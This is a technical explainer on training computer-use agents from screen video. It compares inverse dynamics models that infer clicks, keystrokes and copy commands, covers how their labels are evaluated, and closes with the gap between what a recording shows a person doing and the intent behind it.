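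Tutorials are still useful for learning to operate software. They demonstrate features that most people rarely use, usually one step at a time and with a clear view of the screen. The dataset from Xiong and colleagues covers more than 1,500 applications and websites, far more than any of the logged collections. Tutorials are a weaker source for learning how people complete long tasks.

Other footage could fill some of that gap. A coding livestream can't be edited before viewers see it. p(doom)'s *AGI-CAST* consists of more than 600 hours of the group's own researchers at work, recorded as it happened. That is still far less than the 300,000 hours of short, narrated instruction. The group also hopes to train on the billions of hours of unrecorded screen work that people do in their jobs, which would require consent from those people and often from their employers.

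## Inferring clicks and keystrokes from video

An inverse dynamics model (IDM) must infer when each action in a recording happened, what kind of action it was, and details such as where the person clicked or what they typed. Designs differ mostly in how much video the model receives at once. A short window keeps the model small and simple to train, but the evidence for an action sometimes appears only after the window ends. Instead of training an IDM, some teams prompt a large general-purpose model to write down the actions.

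### One action for each pair of screens

The shortest possible window is two consecutive screens. In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) trained an IDM to take such a pair and output the single action that led from the first screen to the second. The action is one of six types: click, release, move, scroll, type and wait. A "click" here means only pressing the mouse button down, so a drag consists of a click, a move and a release.

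Earlier systems chained together a general model, a detector for buttons and text fields, and hand-written rules. Each step added errors, and Song and colleagues put the accuracy of one such system at around 70%. Predicting the action from two images in a single step leaves fewer places for errors to build up.

A ready-made image model, SigLIP-2, first turns both screens into lists of numbers, and four further layers compare them. The result goes to three output parts. One picks the type of action, and another picks the horizontal and vertical position, each as a whole number from 0 to 999. The third is a small text decoder based on GPT-2, an early language model, and it writes out any typed text piece by piece. Training reduces the sum of their errors:

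$$-\log p(k) - \log p(x) - \log p(y) - \sum_i \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $k$ is the true action type, $x$ and $y$ are its true position, and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the pieces of the text. Terms that don't apply are omitted, so a release uses only the first term and a click uses the first three.

The team had the model predict each coordinate as one of 1,000 classes instead of a continuous number, because this made training more stable. Classes might help when the two screens are equally consistent with different clicks, such as one on "OK" at position 300 and one on "Cancel" at position 500. A model that minimizes its average squared error would answer 400, where there is no button. With classes, it can give each button a probability of one half and then pick one. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, each class covers about two pixels, which is precise enough for almost any button.

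A program generated the training data for this model, so nobody had to log their work. It opened web pages from a public crawl of the internet, performed random actions and saved the screens before and after each one, producing more than 600,000 labeled transitions. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* used the same method. Random actions were ineffective in Minecraft, but a single random click on a web page often has a visible effect.

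The IDM trained only on web pages, but the team then applied it to videos of 69 applications, including audio editors and programming tools. Buttons and text boxes look similar enough across programs that much of the training probably carries over. Keyboard shortcuts are a clearer problem, because none of the six types covers them. When the person in the renaming example presses F2 and a box opens around the file name, the IDM has to give this some other label. The frame rate also matters. Song and colleagues sampled the videos at one frame per second to filter them. If the IDM labels frames that far apart, a click and its release will usually fall between the same two frames, and the IDM can label only one of them.

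### Finding the moment before reading the details

Lu and colleagues divide the work between two models. They fine-tuned both from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, on the logged OpenCUA recordings. The first model receives ten seconds of video at 4 frames per second and lists every action with its type, start time and end time, such as a click from 1.5 to 2.0 seconds. The second receives only the stretch of video around one action and outputs the action's position or the typed text.

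Splitting the work lets the two models use different frame rates. Searching for actions requires long stretches of video, which would be expensive at full speed. Reading a click requires many frames from a very short stretch. For an action that lasts $\Delta t$ seconds, the second model receives

$$f = \min\{30,\ \max\{4,\ \lfloor 20/\Delta t \rfloor\}\}$$

frames per second. A half-second click gets the maximum rate of 30, or 15 frames in all, while five seconds of typing get a rate of 4, or 20 frames.

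Before training, the team merged runs of small events in the logs into single actions, so typing "budget-2026" became one label with one piece of text. After merging, the 23 hours of recordings set aside for testing contained about one action every four seconds.

The second model also predicts the type of action, so it can correct a click that the first model listed as a drag, but it can't recover an action that the first model missed. The timing is coarser than the millisecond precision the paper describes, because neighboring frames are 250 milliseconds apart at 4 frames per second. Many people double-click faster than that, so the first model has to recognize those double-clicks from their results, such as a folder opening.

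p(doom) does both jobs with one model. The group started from a newer open model in the same family, Qwen3-VL-8B, and used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The model receives ten screenshots taken at 5 per second, so it covers two seconds at a time. A text label from F00 to F09 precedes each screenshot. The output is a list in which each entry gives a frame, a type of action and the details. For part of the renaming video, the list might contain a left click at F01 and the F2 key at F07. Frames in which nothing happens get no entry.

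p(doom) also has a rule for which frame gets the label. If the effect of an action first appears between two frames, the action belongs to the earlier one. This keeps the effect out of the policy's input. Suppose the label F2 sat on the first frame with the open box. A policy trained on it would learn to press F2 when the box is already open, which is useless to an agent that has to open it.

The entry for a click records only the mouse button. Separate entries give the distance and direction of cursor movements, with 1,000 equal to the full width or height of the screen. To find out what the person clicked, a developer must know where the cursor started and add up the movements since then. According to the documentation, the model's movement sizes can be noisy, so these sums may drift over a long recording. The IDM from Song and colleagues avoids this by giving the position directly.

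Most footage to be labeled is also longer than two seconds. Even the clips in p(doom)'s *IDM Eval Set* last five seconds, so the model has to process each one in several pieces. If the pieces don't overlap, a key press at the end of one may take effect at the start of the next.

### Delaying the actions by a tenth of a second

The Minecraft IDM divided time into 50-millisecond steps and predicted an action for each. On a desktop, most of those predictions are wasted. Renaming a file in ten seconds takes 200 steps but only 14 actions (a click, F2, 11 characters and Enter), ignoring cursor movements. The Generalist-IDM from Choi and colleagues predicts the next event and when it happens, so it can skip the time between events and use more of its limited input for informative frames and events.

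The model is a fine-tuned version of InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model. It works through a recording in order, as a language model works through a text, with screens and input events mixed in one sequence. Predicting the next event from everything before it would put the model in the same position as a policy. The team therefore shifted the screens forward in time relative to the actions by an offset $\tau$. Training reduces

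$$-\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_{t+\tau},\ a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

so the model receives all earlier actions and the screens up to slightly after the action it has to name.

Choi and colleagues tried five offsets on six games. With no offset, the model predicted 39% of key presses correctly, and its mouse movements had almost no correlation with the real ones. An offset of 50 milliseconds was enough to recover the mouse movements, but key-press accuracy reached only 49%. It rose to 73% at 100 milliseconds, and longer offsets made little difference. Key presses probably need a longer offset because a character takes a few frames to start a jump or draw a weapon, while moving the mouse turns the view almost immediately. The team chose 100 milliseconds, which is two frames of the 20-frame-per-second video it labels.

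Training took about 192 hours of H100 processor time and cost roughly $800. The model can also adjust to a player's mouse settings, which determine how far the view turns for a given hand movement. In Battlefield 6, a game that was not in its training data, its estimates of mouse movement were initially off by a factor of more than three. When the team began the sequence with a stretch of real input from that game, the error fell below 10%. This correction would be most useful for internet video, but it can't be used there because the real input isn't available.

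A tenth of a second suits games because they respond almost at once. Office software often responds quickly too. For example, a button may change shade when clicked. But some actions have no visible result until much later.

### Filling in a whole clip

Standard Intelligence designed its IDM for those cases and used it to label the video for its agent FDM-1. The model receives all the frames of a clip together, with blanks between them for the actions. During training, the company hid the actions in logged recordings and the model learned to restore them, a method called masked diffusion. To label a new clip, the program starts with every action blank. The model assigns probabilities to the possible actions at each blank, and the program fills in only the blanks with the highest-confidence predictions. It then runs the model again with the new labels as evidence. The labeling is complete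 after 16 rounds.

One minute of video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames. If each frame has one blank, each round fills about 113 blanks on average. Early rounds fill in the easy labels, and later rounds fill in the ambiguous ones, when more of the surrounding labels are known.

The company also tried two alternatives, and both did worse. One was CTC, a training method from speech recognition that learns the order of the labels without being given their exact times. The other used ordinary classification to predict every position at once, which made typos extremely common. This may be because each position was predicted independently of the others. If a "K" appears on the screen and the key press is equally likely to belong to frame 40 or frame 41, a model that labels each frame separately may write the K twice or leave it out. A model that fills the blanks in rounds can put the K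 at frame 40 first and then leave frame 41 empty.

Standard Intelligence also found that the masked model overfitted much more slowly than models that use only earlier frames. Overfitting means memorizing the training recordings instead of learning rules that apply to new ones, so the masked model could learn more from the 40,000 hours of logged work.

### Working out a copy command from the paste

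Copying and pasting shows why later frames matter. Suppose someone in a recording transfers an invoice number from an email to a spreadsheet. They highlight "INV-4471" at 4 seconds, switch to the spreadsheet at 9 seconds, and click an empty cell at 20 seconds. At 21 seconds, the complete number appears in the cell from one frame to the next. They must have pressed Ctrl+C sometime between 4 and 9 seconds, although the screen didn't change when they did.

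All the actions start out blank. The drag across the invoice number and the click on the cell are the easiest to fill in, because the cursor, the highlight and the selected cell are all visible. The paste comes next. Eight characters appeared in a thirtieth of a second, too fast for typing, and no menu opened, so the person almost certainly pressed Ctrl+V.

Given the inferred Ctrl+V, the number must have come from the clipboard. The person had highlighted exactly that number in the email, and it stayed there, so they didn't cut it. A copy command between the 4- and 9-second marks explains all of this.

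Bayes' rule shows how much the paste adds. Suppose people copy 30% of the text they highlight. If they copied a piece of text, assume an 80% chance that it appears all at once somewhere else in the clip. If they didn't, assume a chance of 0.1%, since they might have copied the same text earlier. The probability that they copied it, given the paste, is then

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.001} \approx 0.997$$

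The numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend on them much. "No action" was the better label for those five seconds until the video showed the paste, which makes a copy command nearly certain.

The exact moment of the copy command remains unknown, because the five seconds in which it could have happened contain 150 frames that look the same. This probably does little harm when training a policy, as long as the label falls after the highlighting and before the switch to the spreadsheet. If the person never pastes, the copy command cannot be recovered at all.

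The paste must also lie within the clip. Standard Intelligence reports that minutes of footage are enough to label such commands in almost any video. Its video encoder, which compresses frames before the model processes them, fits about 20 minutes into 200,000 tokens, the units of model input. That would cover a paragraph pasted ten minutes after copying, if the IDM works on clips that long. The other designs can use far less later footage. The last column of the table is inferred from how each design works, not from tests.

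| IDM | Footage after the copy command that it can use | Likely label for the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | The next screen | Wait |
| Lu and colleagues | The rest of a ten-second clip | None, since the paste comes at least 12 seconds later |
| p(doom) | Less than two seconds | None |
| Choi and colleagues | 0.1 seconds | None |
| Standard Intelligence | The rest of the clip | Ctrl+C |

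The IDM from Song and colleagues has no label for the paste either, but it could describe it as typing "INV-4471". An agent that types the number gets the same result, so the missing shortcut does no harm here. Typing can't replace pasting when the content is a picture or a formatted table.

### Prompting a general-purpose model

Xiong and colleagues argue that IDMs rely on small visual changes over short periods and do not capture the purpose behind an action. This criticism fits most of the designs above, but applies less to one that labels minutes of video together. Their method gives the video to Gemini 3 Pro in segments of up to four minutes. With each later segment, Gemini also receives its written results from the earlier ones, so it can follow a task that spans segments. It describes the person's task and lists the actions, giving each a time, a type, a reason and a description of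 the target, such as "the Save button at the top right".

Fitting four minutes of video into the model requires compressing the frames, which makes small buttons hard to locate. A second stage therefore takes three sharp frames from the original video, one at the stated time and the others half a second before and after. Gemini checks them one by one until it can locate the target, then gives its position in that frame. If it can't locate the target in any of them, the team deletes the action. This leaves a gap in the trajectory, because the next screen results from an action that is no longer in the record.

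Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Master*, use cheap signals to decide where the expensive model should look. They transcribe the narration, split it at words like "then" and "next", and keep the parts that mention an operation such as clicking or dragging. A separate program marks the times at which the picture changes sharply. A moment becomes a candidate if the two signals nearly coincide:

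$$|t_{\text{narration}} - t_{\text{picture}}| \le T$$

where $T$ is a fixed time limit. A general-purpose model then compares the frames before and after each candidate, discards changes that nobody's action caused and adds visible steps that the signals missed. It labels the remaining actions in batches and finally checks whether the whole sequence makes sense.

This approach suits narrated tutorials but would work poorly on a recording of someone working in silence. It also has trouble with the copy command, because the screen doesn't change when the presenter copies something, even if they say "copy this". The general-purpose model could still add the step, but it is instructed not to guess at missing steps to explain a jump.

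### Cost, precision and dependence

A general-purpose model needs no logged recordings and can label phone videos and unfamiliar programs without new training, but every piece of video costs money to label. Xiong and colleagues paid 7.6 cents per sample, about 6.5 cents to extract the actions and 1.1 cents to locate them. They don't define a sample. If it means one trajectory, labeling cost about $3.20 per hour of video. If it means a four-minute segment, their 300,000 hours contain at least 4.5 million samples, and labeling cost about $340,000 in total, or $1.15 per hour.

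Either figure is low compared with paying people. Song and colleagues put the cost of OpenCUA's human demonstrations at about $1.45 per task, or more than $32,000 for 22,000 tasks that took six months to collect. But at $1.15 to $3.20 an hour, labeling Standard Intelligence's 11 million hours of video would cost roughly $13 million to $35 million. A team with its own IDM has to pay for logged recordings, training and computing time, but most of these models are small, and the first two costs don't grow with the amount of video, so the case for an IDM gets stronger as the collection grows.

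It is less clear which approach labels more precisely. In a test by Song and colleagues, their IDM got the action and its details right in 91.7% of cases, compared with 70.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the IDM had been trained on the same kind of automatically generated web actions used in the test, and Xiong and colleagues used a newer and larger model than Gemini 2.5 Flash. They checked 200 of their own labels by hand and judged over 95% of them accurate.

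The two approaches also produce different kinds of labels. Gemini's times can be wrong by half a second and still lead to a usable screenshot with a click marked on it. For a policy that acts 30 times a second, the labels must specify the thirtieth of a second in which a key went down and how the cursor moved in between. Currently, only a trained IDM provides that. A general-purpose model is better suited to recognizing the task, and a developer can use both. Lu and colleagues, for example, infer the actions with their IDM and have GPT-5 write the reasons.

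Relying on another company's model means paying a fee and risking that the company will raise its prices or retire the model, after which nobody can produce matching labels for new video. When Xiong and colleagues replaced such a model with Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, label quality fell by 15–20%, mostly in timing and position. Yu and colleagues found that stronger labeling models consistently produced better agents, and that an agent gained much less from data it had labeled itself. They list this dependence on the labeling model among the limitations of their method. Lu and colleagues, p(doom), and Choi and colleagues also built their IDMs on existing vision-language models, but ones that anyone can download and keep.

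Yu and colleagues reduce the damage from wrong labels by also using the videos as a source of new tasks. They break each labeled workflow into reusable operations, combine these into new tasks and have an agent carry them out in virtual machines, where software records every action exactly and a program checks the result. The agent still trains on some trajectories taken directly from video, but errors in labeling the tutorials don't affect the accuracy of the actions recorded in the virtual machines.

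### Codes learned without any labels

Another approach starts without labels and learns its own codes, called latent actions, for what changes between frames. In a typical version, one model compares two consecutive frames and summarizes the difference as a code $z_t$ from a small set, and a second model reconstructs the later frame from the earlier one and the code. Because the code is too small to hold the whole picture, it has to capture the change. A policy can then learn to predict codes from unlabeled video, but a computer can't execute them, so developers still need some logged recordings to connect the codes to real keys and clicks. Choi and colleagues cite work in robotics in which such pretraining made learning from video more scalable and robust. On a desktop, however, a code may describe a change that the person didn't cause, such as a notification or a page that finished loading.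 The model also can't detect Ctrl+C by comparing two consecutive frames, because it changes nothing on the screen.

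## Checking the inferred actions

Since web video has no input log to check against, developers test the labeling model on other recordings and assume the result carries over. Published scores range from 0.14 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the type of action and the test design.

### Which actions leave evidence on the screen

An action is easy to infer if it changes the visible interface, as typing into a text box does. Pillai and colleagues distinguish four other parts of the desktop state, which can change while the screen looks almost the same. Ctrl+C changes only the hidden application state, and Ctrl+S mainly changes the saved file. A command that converts a file in the background changes the running processes, but its result may appear a minute later, when the person is doing something else. If a colleague phones to correct the request, the task context and the right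 next action change, but the recording contains no trace of the call.

Different actions can also produce the same change on screen. If a person highlights a sentence and it vanishes, they may have pressed Delete, Backspace or Ctrl+X. Confusing Delete with Backspace is harmless, because they do the same thing here. But only Ctrl+X puts the sentence on the clipboard, so an agent that learned to press Delete couldn't paste the sentence later. When several sequences of actions could have produced the same change, Song and colleagues choose the shortest, which works as long as the sequences also match in their effects that don't show on screen.

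The screen also changes without any input, and a labeling model can mistake a notification for the result of a click. *T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model may also invent coordinates when it has to locate a button that is covered or hasn't appeared yet, basing them on where such buttons usually are, such as a corner for a close button. The team discards coordinates it can't verify and reuses the rejected steps as training examples in which the right answer is that the target is absent.

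The benchmark from Pillai and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common ambiguous actions are. People did office jobs on Linux while a recorder logged their input, and the team took one screenshot from just before each action and one from just after. A second person kept only the pairs that supported a single answer, which left 1,550 of 2,732. Up to 43% of the actions could not be identified reliably from two screenshots, although a longer clip would settle some of them.

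### Tests in which the model has to find the actions

A model that labels a whole recording can invent actions or miss them. Precision $P$ is the share of reported actions that really happened, and recall $R$ is the share of real actions that the model reported. The F1 score combines them,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and is low if either is low. Lu and colleagues tested the first of their two models, which finds the actions, on 23 hours of logged recordings. For the second, which reads the details, they had people check 500 predictions on YouTube tutorials by hand.

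| Action | Real actions in the logged test | Precision | Recall | F1 | Details right in the hand check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 14,247 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 71% of 324 |
| Drag | 1,462 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 37% of 22 |
| Key press | 842 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 36% of 47 |
| Scroll | 1,691 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 74% of 34 |
| Typing | 2,040 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 67% of 73 |
| All | 20,282 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 65.8% of 500 |

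The model found only about 70 of the 842 key presses, which the team attributes to how little they change the screen. The overall F1 is still 0.78 because clicks make up 70% of the test.

Both tests are lenient in some respects. The logged test counted a prediction as correct if it had the same type as a real action and overlapped with it in time at all. It ignored position, so a click on the wrong button could still count. In the hand check, reviewers asked whether the predicted action would plausibly produce the change on the screen, so they would have accepted Delete for Ctrl+X. The figure for drags comes from 22 cases, 8 of them correct, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 57%.

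Combining the two results gives a rough estimate of how many actions are labeled correctly. The first model predicted 85 actions for every 100 real ones. If 65.8% of predicted actions have the right details, about 56 of the 100 are labeled correctly. If the hand check covered only actions that really happened, the number falls to 46. Either way, about half of the person's actions enter the training data with correct labels. The estimate mixes logged recordings with YouTube videos, but a manual check of ten tutorials also found the model recovered about 70% of actions.

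p(doom) reports an F1 of 0.86 for its IDM on 44 clips that people had verified by hand. At five seconds each, that is less than four minutes of video, all of it office work on Macs. For cursor movements, the documentation gives a cosine similarity of 0.99 but an $R^2$ of only 0.66. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length, so the model nearly always knows which way the cursor went but is much less sure how far. The documentation also warns that the model can miss or invent actions that leave no visual evidence.

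### Tests in which one action is given

In other tests, the model is given a pair of screens and has to identify what happened between them, so it doesn't have to search. The IDM from Song and colleagues named the right type of action in 95.8% of such cases, and got both the type and the details right in 91.7%. It did best on waiting, at 97%, and worst on typing, at 86%. The test had 100 automated web actions of each type. It included no keyboard shortcuts, and the team had already removed pairs that differed by fewer than 50 pixels, except for waits, so the test left out most of the actions that are hardest to see.

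In July 2026, Pillai and colleagues tested eight families of general-purpose models on their 1,550 pairs. The best F1 scores were 0.96 for clicks, 0.95 for text entry, 0.76 for drags, 0.72 for scrolls and 0.66 for key commands. Detecting a key command was much easier than identifying the exact keys, which no model did correctly more than 46% of the time. These results probably somewhat overstate how well the models would label web video, because the team allowed up to three retries per pair and kept the best result, and a developer without the correct answers couldn't tell which result was best.

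In *EvoGUI*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a similar test from logged web sessions, with only three types of action: clicking, typing and selecting. The best of 28 models got the type right in 75.0% of cases, and both the type and the exact text or option in 65.4%. The team also gave one model, Qwen3.5-27B, black images instead of screenshots. Its accuracy on the type of action fell only from 57.5% to 43.1%, so much of its score came from guessing which actions are common.

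### Why the scores can't be ranked

Lu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.82 for clicks. A program that always answered "click" would get 0.83 on the benchmark from Pillai and colleagues, because every pair in it contains exactly one action and 71% of those actions are clicks. It would be useless for labeling video, where the main difficulty is finding the clicks.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B was included in two of the tests. It named the right type of action in 84.3% of cases in the test by Song and colleagues, but in only 52.2% in the one by Yang and colleagues, even though it had three types to choose from there instead of six. The prompts differed, Yang and colleagues shrank the screenshots to 512 pixels on the longer side, and only Song and colleagues had removed nearly invisible changes. The 32-point gap for the same model is larger than most gaps between models that either team reports, so scores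 from different tests are weak evidence of which labeler is better.

Error tolerances also differ between studies. Pillai and colleagues score click position by averaging the success rate over error margins from zero to 20% of the screen's diagonal. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, the widest margin is 441 pixels, so a click counted as a success could be on a different button or even in a different window. Xiong and colleagues report a hand-checked accuracy of over 95%, but this figure excludes the actions they deleted.

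### Ten correct steps in a row

A task usually takes many steps, and even a fairly accurate labeler seldom gets a long sequence entirely right. If each step is right with probability 0.658 and errors are independent, the chance that ten steps in a row are all right is

$$0.658^{10} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1.5%. At 91.7% per step it would be 42%, and at 95% it would be 60%. The trajectories from Lu and colleagues average 39 steps. At 65.8% per step, one trajectory in about 12 million would be free of errors, so we would expect none among the 39,000 videos they labeled.

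In practice errors aren't independent. An IDM that misreads one program's dark menus will make many errors in videos of that program and few elsewhere, which leaves more sequences intact than the formula predicts. Missed actions leave fewer intact, because the 65.8% applies only to actions the model reported, and a sequence with a missing step is broken even if every remaining label is right.

### When training can still profit from wrong labels

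Behavior cloning can learn from sequences that contain some wrong labels, because it learns from each step separately. Suppose many videos show the same "Save changes?" box, and 65.8% of the labels correctly place the click on "Save" while the rest are scattered over the screen. The policy learns to give "Save" a probability of about 0.658 and every other point a very low probability. An agent that always takes the most likely action will click "Save" every time, but one that samples from these probabilities will also reproduce the errors.

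Systematic errors don't average out like this. If the IDM misses 92% of key presses, the most common label for the moment a key is pressed is "no action". In the renaming example, the trajectory would go straight from the click on the file to typing "budget-2026". An agent trained on many such trajectories may skip F2 and start typing right after the click, which on Windows jumps to a file whose name begins with those letters instead of renaming the selected file.

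Lu and colleagues limited the effect of labeling errors by training first on the video and then on clean human demonstrations. Their agent completed 15.8% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 9.3% for one trained only on the clean data. So labels of this quality can be useful in pretraining.

Song and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much label quality matters, because they labeled the same 53,125 videos twice, once with their own IDM and once with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, then fine-tuned agents on each set of labels. The accuracies in the table come from their web test, since the videos have no logs.

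| Agent and benchmark | Before training | After training on labels from UI-TARS (72.3% right) | After training on labels from the IDM (91.7% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OSWorld-Verified | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

The worse labels helped Qwen, which could barely operate a computer, and harmed UI-TARS, which already could. UI-TARS had produced those labels itself, so training on them could teach it little and may have reinforced its mistakes. It completed about 13 fewer of the 369 tasks in OSWorld-Verified. Chance could explain part of that drop, but its score fell on the Windows benchmark too. A reasonable working rule is that inferred labels help an agent only where they are better than its own guesses.

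Labeling errors are less likely to average out when a developer puts a few labeled videos into the prompt as examples instead of training on them. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.7 and 0.5 points lower with examples labeled by UI-TARS than with no examples. With examples labeled by the IDM, they scored 2.5 and 1.6 points higher than with no examples.

### A procedure for checking labels

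A developer should first set aside logged recordings that the IDM never trains on. Holding back every recording from certain people and certain programs is better than holding back random clips, because clips from one recording share the same windows and habits. About 400 examples of an action type give a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. At the rates in the test by Lu and colleagues, 11 hours of recording contain that many key presses. But middle-button clicks are so rare in their training logs that collecting 400 would take more than 1,000 hours of ordinary work. Asking people to perform the rare actions on purpose takes less time. Standard Intelligence could get 400 hours for testing by setting aside 1% of its logged recordings.

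Next, the developer scores each action type separately, reporting both precision and recall. The developer should set the tolerances beforehand, based on how the inferred actions will be used. A click, for example, naturally counts as correct if the point falls inside the right button. The developer can easily check how much the model gets from the picture by comparing its score with its score on black images and with the score for always predicting the most common action.

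The developer can test the labels by replaying them. This means opening the same program in a virtual machine, restoring the state from before the action, carrying out the inferred action and comparing the result with the next screen in the recording. Restoring the state before every step keeps one wrong label from affecting the checks on later ones. A script can also inspect what the screen doesn't show, such as the clipboard or the name stored on the disk, and would distinguish Delete from Ctrl+X if the logged recordings show which one the person used. Replay is impractical for software that the developer can't install, or for tasks that depend on someone's account and files.

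Hand review should concentrate on programs that are missing from the logged recordings. Reviewers also need to watch stretches where the inverse dynamics model (IDM) reported no actions, because checking only the reported actions can't reveal missed ones. Tutorials that show each key press on screen could help. The developer can mask the displayed keys, run the IDM, and compare its output with the keys that were masked.

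It is also useful to record how the software arrived at each label. Xie and colleagues do this at every stage, because finding the active stretches, recognizing the actions and locating their targets fail independently and at different rates. With this record, if a reviewer later discovers that the IDM labels Ctrl as Cmd in Windows videos, the developer can find and correct those labels without discarding the rest.

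## Why a recording shows what was done but not why

Suppose an inverse dynamics model correctly labels every click, shortcut and typed word in a recording at the right moment, even the copy commands that left no trace on the screen. An agent trained on this recording could still do the wrong thing for its user, because the labels don't include what the recorded person wanted or knew. The intent gap is the difference between what a recording shows a person doing and the goal, reasons and constraints behind it. Better labeling can't narrow this gap, because it remains even when every label is correct.

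### From the keystroke to the reason

Suppose a purchasing clerk opens a spreadsheet of approved suppliers, deletes the row for a paper company and saves the file. An explanation of these actions can stop at any of four levels.

| Level | In this example | What a perfectly labeled recording contains |
|---|---|---|
| Input event | Right-click on row 14, "Delete row", Ctrl+S | All of it |
| Task | Remove the paper company from the list | Usually enough to work it out |
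| Wider purpose | Reduce the number of suppliers, react to a late delivery, or drop a firm that went bankrupt | Hints at best |
| Constraints and knowledge | The manager said by phone to keep any supplier with open orders, and the clerk knew that this one had none | Usually nothing |

The last level also includes options the clerk rejected. The clerk may have considered marking the row "inactive" but remembered that the ordering system ignores that column. A thought like this produces no input, so even a perfect log would omit it. An agent that learned from the recording could perform the steps for deleting a row correctly but use them on a supplier that still owes the company a delivery.

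Researchers who sort computer use into levels often make the task the highest level. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, distinguish input operations, their effects in the interface, methods such as editing or searching, and goals. They point out that the interface level shows what occurred but not why, since ticking a box could narrow a product search or complete a form. Their goal level supplies reasons such as exporting a spreadsheet as a PDF, but it doesn't cover why the person needed the PDF. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, defines an intention as a self-contained objective behind one continuous series of actions in a single session, so its intentions are also tasks.

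Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, add a level for long-term pursuits, such as building a stable home. They also ask each person about their circumstances before observing them, because screenshots don't reliably show, for example, that someone is caring for a relative. The constraints in the last row of the table are part of what Pillai and colleagues call the task context, which a screenshot may not show at all.

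Much of that context can arise away from the computer. González and Mark (2004), in *Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness*, followed 14 analysts, developers and managers at an investment management company for about three days each. The participants spent 39% of the day on a computer, including email, and another 39% in meetings, talking to colleagues or on the phone. A screen recorder would have missed most of the second 39%.

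More of this talk now happens in chats and video calls, which appear on the screen, but a silent recording of a call shows little more than faces. Microsoft reported in 2025 that 57% of meetings were ad hoc calls without a calendar invitation, so many of them probably had no written agenda. These figures measure time and don't show how many reasons a recording would miss, since a remark that changes the whole task can take five seconds.

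Even watching someone in person doesn't always make their actions clear. In González and Mark's study, the observer sat directly behind each person, could see the screen and the notes on the desk, and heard at least one side of every conversation nearby. Some events were still unclear, and the observer had to ask about them at the end of the day.

### Why more footage may not settle the question

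A developer might hope that enough footage will eventually reveal the purpose. For some kinds of footage it can't, for the following reasons:

1. People with different goals can take the same actions.
2. An observation changes the odds between two goals only if it is more likely under one of them than under the other.
3. Some observations are equally likely under both.
4. So any amount of footage that contains only such observations leaves the odds where they were.

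Sapkota and colleagues give the example of a person researching a city they have never visited. The person might be building a stable home for a growing family or leaving a community where they no longer belong. They argue that more data or better models can't always resolve this ambiguity.

Call the two motives $g_1$ and $g_2$, and let $e_1, \dots, e_n$ be the observations. If each observation is independent of the others once the motive is given, Bayes' rule says

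$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)}{P(g_2 \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)} = \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(e_i \mid g_1)}{P(e_i \mid g_2)}$$

Suppose the odds start even and the person searches for apartments. Anyone who moves needs an apartment, so each search is equally likely under both motives, and the odds are still even after 500 searches. Then the person looks up school districts, and suppose this is eight times as likely for someone with a growing family. The odds become 8 to 1, and the probability of the family motive rises to $8/9$, or about 89%.

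The third premise is the weakest, because apartment searches are rarely perfectly neutral and families look for more bedrooms. If each search were just 1% more likely under the family motive, 209 searches would also bring the odds to 8 to 1, since $1.01^{209} \approx 8$. But the observer would have to know that 1% accurately. An observer who assumes it when the true difference is zero will become 89% confident after the same 209 searches, with no basis. The searches also aren't independent in practice. One early decision to look for three bedrooms can explain all of them, in which case they count as a single piece of evidence.

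Whether the uncertainty does any harm depends on what the agent has to do next. Suggesting better filters for the apartment search would be useful under either motive. But an agent that doesn't know about the family has no reason to bring up schools unless the person asks.

### What a policy learns when the goal is missing

When people at the same screen took different actions, the behavior-cloning loss is lowest if the policy's probabilities match how often people took each one. If the policy receives no statement of the goal $g$, it therefore learns

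$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_g P(g \mid o)\, P(a \mid o, g)$$

where $o$ is everything the policy does receive, such as the current screen and the earlier ones. This is an average of what people with each goal would do, weighted by how common each goal was among the recorded people who reached that point. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general result. An imitator that lacks some of the expert's information learns the expert's average behavior given the information that it has.

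Suppose someone closes a document and a "Save changes?" box appears. Among the recorded people, 70% wanted to keep their changes and clicked "Save", while 30% wanted to discard them. The policy learns to give "Save" a probability of 0.7. An agent that always takes the most likely action will save for everyone, including a user who was only trying out edits and wants none of them. If 70% of its users also want to keep their changes, it is right 70% of the time. An agent that samples from the probabilities is right only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, and some of its errors discard work the user wanted to keep.

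Scattered labeling errors could also leave the probability of "Save" at 0.7. Better labels would then push it toward 1, but they wouldn't change it if the other 30% had a different goal. A developer can't tell which problem they have from the policy's probabilities alone.

The average can also be worse than anything a recorded person would do. In one example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and must reach a goal at one end. The expert knows which end, but the imitator sees only the neighboring positions, so it learns to step left or right with equal probability until it sees an end. If the corridor extends 20 steps each way, this takes 361 steps on average, while an agent that kept walking in one direction would see an end after 19.

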